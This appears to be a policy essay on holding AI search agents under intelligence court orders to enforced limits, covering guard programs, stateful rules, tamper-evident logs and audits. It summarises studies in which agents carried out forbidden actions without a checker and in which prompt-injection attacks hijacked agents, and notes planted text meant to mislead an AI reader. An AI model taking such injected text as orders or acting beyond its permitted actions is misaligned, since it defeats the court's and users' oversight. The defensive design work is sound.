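The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written after the Snowden disclosures, describes how an agency could enforce such limits. The agency would isolate the data so that the only way to reach it is to submit a query to a program called the guard. The guard applies the rules, passes on permitted queries and records every query and result in a separately protected log. The report recommends keeping the guard as small and simple as possible. People can check a short program, but a general-purpose database has tens of millions of lines of code, too many to check thoroughly.

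Limits on dates and data sets are the easiest to enforce because ordinary databases can already do it. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains that products such as PostgreSQL and SQL Server can add a policy's conditions to any query a user writes. If the agent queried the database for messages about Kestrin, the database would search only for those from the permitted period.

The limit on distance is harder to enforce. A common form of access control labels each item with the people who may see it, and the NSA has used a version of this. The National Research Council notes that labels cannot enforce a rule such as "trace contacts for at most two hops", because the rule restricts the procedure rather than the data. To enforce it, the guard has to keep a record of earlier steps. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, call such rules stateful. If a user asks an AI assistant to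 refund last week's payment, for example, their software lets the assistant send money only after it has read the transaction history, and only to a sender and for an amount listed there. A guard could similarly allow a search for Bellmar only after an earlier search had returned a message naming Bellmar.

A search agent is easier to control than an analyst in one respect. The National Research Council thought it impractical to track what analysts do with search results, because analysts copy them into spreadsheets and share them with colleagues. If an agent can reach the data only through the guard, every later query also passes through it, so the guard can monitor the whole chain of queries.

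### Tests on AI agents

Researchers have measured how well fixed rules restrain AI agents, mostly in simulated customer service and office work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check finishes without an error. Missing information therefore leads to a refusal. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the program applies them exactly as written.

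Agents built on five models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the checker and none with it. When the checker reported which rule they had broken, the agents completed 70.9 percent of their tasks, against 72.7 percent without any checks. Under a much stricter setup that let agents read records but change nothing, the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. It did not fall in the one field where the tasks required no changes. A search agent only reads, so intelligence work would probably see something closer to the smaller drop, though an order that limits what the agent may read would also reduce the share of tasks it completes.

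The rules also have to match the policy they came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into fixed rules. The share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in an airline test and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in a retail test. Each check took microseconds. But 37 percent of the model's draft airline rules and 13 percent of its draft retail rules were defective. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before an agent used any tool, including the tools that identify customers.

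Another rule, from a trial in telecommunications, contradicted the policy it was meant to enforce. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade them to request payment of overdue bills. Replaying recorded conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs. A judge who signed an order in English could not be sure that the database was enforcing it, so the court should approve the rules in the form the software runs, after someone has replayed them over past searches.

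Strict rules about where a term comes from can also keep an agent from doing its job. In one set of office tasks, Yu and colleagues let the agent act only on things the user had named. Of 105 attacks, 15 had been succeeding, and the rule stopped them all, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The analyst's own words appear in only two of the twelve chip queries, so an order limited to terms the analyst had named would end the search almost immediately. This is the reason to allow discovered terms within a fixed distance.

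Rules written separately for each request have a related weakness. *Progent* (2025) reported that such rules cut the success rate of attacks on AI agents from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and Yu and colleagues reported that they reduced task completion by about three percentage points. When they reran the system with another model, the success rate of attacks fell from 46.5 to 5.6 percent. Three-quarters of the remaining successful attacks came from two tasks, one of which was paying a bill "like last month". The user had not named the recipient's account, so the rules could not include it. An order based only on the analyst's question about Kestrin would have the same gap, because the question does not mention Bellmar or Reyes.

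Tiffany and colleagues tested the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. Their rules excluded 93 to 95 percent of attacks on one benchmark but only 62 to 85 percent on another with longer tasks, which are more like an intelligence investigation. Attacks matter because the people whose messages an agency collects might write text meant to mislead an AI system that reads them. The experiments, which mostly measured forbidden payments, deletions and similar actions, are good evidence that software can hold an agent to a precise rule. They did not test whether a rule for searching private messages was a good one.

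### Records that show tampering

A log protects nobody if the agency can quietly change it. The usual solution gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and the double bar joins the two. *H* is a function that turns any data into a short string, and nobody can practically find different data with the same string. Suppose the agency sends the court the fingerprint of the twelfth entry when the chip search ends. If somebody later deletes Reyes's address from the tenth entry, the fingerprints of the tenth, eleventh and twelfth entries all change, and the last no longer matches the court's copy.

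Cryptographers have gone further by tying access to records to the court's orders. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a scheme that Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2014, when the government was planning to leave phone records with the phone companies. The court publishes a sealed copy of every order, and an investigator can read a record only with a valid order for it whose sealed copy has been published. If somebody challenges the order, the court can unseal the copy to show which record it covered. Tests suggested that the scheme was reasonably fast even for data on a national scale.

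*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for criminal investigations. Judges, police agencies and technology companies post *commitments* to a public ledger that nobody can edit. A commitment hides its contents, but its author cannot change them later. An agency can also post a *zero-knowledge* proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the agency could prove that the email address in its request matches the one in a judge's order, while the public learns neither the address nor the case. The judges can also calculate national totals jointly without showing one another their figures. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the main calculation took less than 20 seconds.

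Other researchers have applied such methods to foreign intelligence. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park) proposes audits that the public could verify even when the rules are secret, as with much of the FISA court's work. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) tests a form of contact chaining, out to three hops, that is meant to protect innocent people's data.

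These schemes fit the start of the chip search better than its later steps. Proving that "Kestrin Devices" matches a sealed order requires only a simple comparison, but proving that Bellmar's name came from a particular secret message would be more complicated, and the public would learn little from that proof about whether the lead was any good.

These systems also depend on several separate parties. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to record events honestly, and rely partly on the company noticing when the police ask for more than the order allows. Under Section 702, the agency that wants to search already holds the messages, so no company can notice an excessive search. The Princeton scheme would work only if another party, such as the court, held the keys to the data. That would be a large change, because agencies need readable text to build their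 indexes and embeddings. In 2015 the National Research Council estimated that general computing on encrypted data was at least a million times too slow to be practical.

A public record of sealed orders would still prevent some abuses. Frankle and colleagues cite the case of a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With such a record, a company that received one of those orders could have looked for the court's entry and found none.

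### What the guard cannot judge

A Section 702 query needs a proper purpose, a factual basis and careful tailoring. The guard can enforce much of the tailoring through dates, budgets and lists of terms. It can check part of the factual basis by confirming that a name came from a message the agent had already found.

Software cannot check an analyst's purpose. An analyst looking for a former partner's mail would type the same address as one with a good reason to look. Tiffany and colleagues state that their software does not judge whether a request is honest. The National Research Council similarly states that authorized staff can always misuse what they see and that only the threat of punishment can deter them. A person therefore has to state the purpose under oath. The order improves on current practice by tying every query to that sworn statement, whereas agencies now need a written reason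 only when the search term identifies an American.

Searches by meaning are harder to limit because the wording of a description does not determine whose messages will match it. The guard can hold the agent to two approved descriptions and 20 results each, but the judge still cannot tell from these limits whose mail the agent will read. Tiffany and colleagues let a rule ask a language model a yes-or-no question, which here could be whether query 12 falls within the investigation's purpose. A court could accept this if the model could only block searches that the guard would otherwise allow, because a model that could also approve searches would be doing the judge's job.

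A court could also confine semantic searches to messages that approved terms have already found. Query 9 could then run on Bellmar's mail. The agent would miss a smuggler who never wrote to Bellmar or mentioned Kestrin, the kind of person semantic search is best at finding. I expect agencies would resist this limit more than any other in the order.

 

An order can also be too broad. Tiffany and colleagues warn that a vague request produces a broad policy, and a court order carries the same risk. If the order allowed spellings two letters away from Kestrin, the guard would also allow searches for "Kerstin", a common first name in Germany and Sweden. Judges in the phone program approved seeds without knowing how many people each chain would reach. For an AI-generated search, the database could run the opening queries before the judge rules and report only the number of messages, people and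 likely Americans they return. The court would have to authorize this trial run, since it would probably count as a query.

### Who runs the guard

A guard works only if every search goes through it. The proof by Sankar and colleagues depends on this condition, and Tiffany and colleagues assume that nobody can bypass their software. The agencies' record gives reason to doubt that the condition would hold, because the NSA's alert list and the FBI's participant filter both ran outside the rules the court had approved. A guard attached to the FBI's ordinary search box would not have checked the filter's searches.

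The National Research Council recommends testing the controls by sending forbidden queries to the running system to see whether it catches them. If testers had tried this on every screen of the FBI's system, they would probably have found the filter sooner. The council also thinks people must check whether the automatic controls are switched on and correctly configured, so some human auditing has to remain.

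The council suggests that agencies could publish the guard's code and general rules while keeping the queries classified, just as cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. Outsiders could then look for errors in the rules, although they would still have to trust that the agency was running the published version. Congress has an opportunity to require such tests because the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and ODNI asked it in November to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

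### Reviewing audits instead of single decisions

Courts could also review how well an agency tests its AI system, rather than reviewing most individual outputs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this "deference to audit". The agency would keep a file on each system covering its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring, changes and the officials responsible. If the agency followed a defined audit process and an independent body verified that it had, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decisions were reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

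One argument for this approach is that judges cannot evaluate a language model but are used to deciding whether an agency followed a sound procedure. It also saves work, because one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions. And it avoids relying on a model's own explanation, which may leave out what determined the result.

Caputo developed the idea for regulations and benefit claims, where the people affected can sue, but people whose messages a search agent has read would seldom find out. The court's outside lawyers could act as challengers if they could see the full file and run their own test queries. Independent auditors are scarce too. Existing reviews of FBI searches rely largely on the National Security Division's work. Until someone outside the agency has tested the system, the court has little reason to presume it works.

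An audit also does little to protect any one person, because an agent might satisfy the auditor even if it wrongly singles out an American in one search out of a hundred. The court could therefore use audits for the searches that pass automatically and keep individual approval for the stops, such as the one before query 10.

Caputo would require an agency to update its file and give notice whenever a change to a model significantly affected the model's results. For a search agent, auditors could run the same test questions before and after the change, then compare how many messages the agent read and how many Americans it asked to search for. The guard would still hold a new model to the same limits, but the new model might use all 30 queries where the old one used 12. The FISA court could require prompt notice of a new model, as it already does for changes to the NSA's rule on human review.

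Caputo also favors remedies aimed at the specific failure. If an audit found a fault in a search agent, the court could suspend the agent and let analysts keep searching by hand. It would not have to choose between renewing the whole program and disrupting it, as it had to in 2025 over the NSA's automatic cross-searches.
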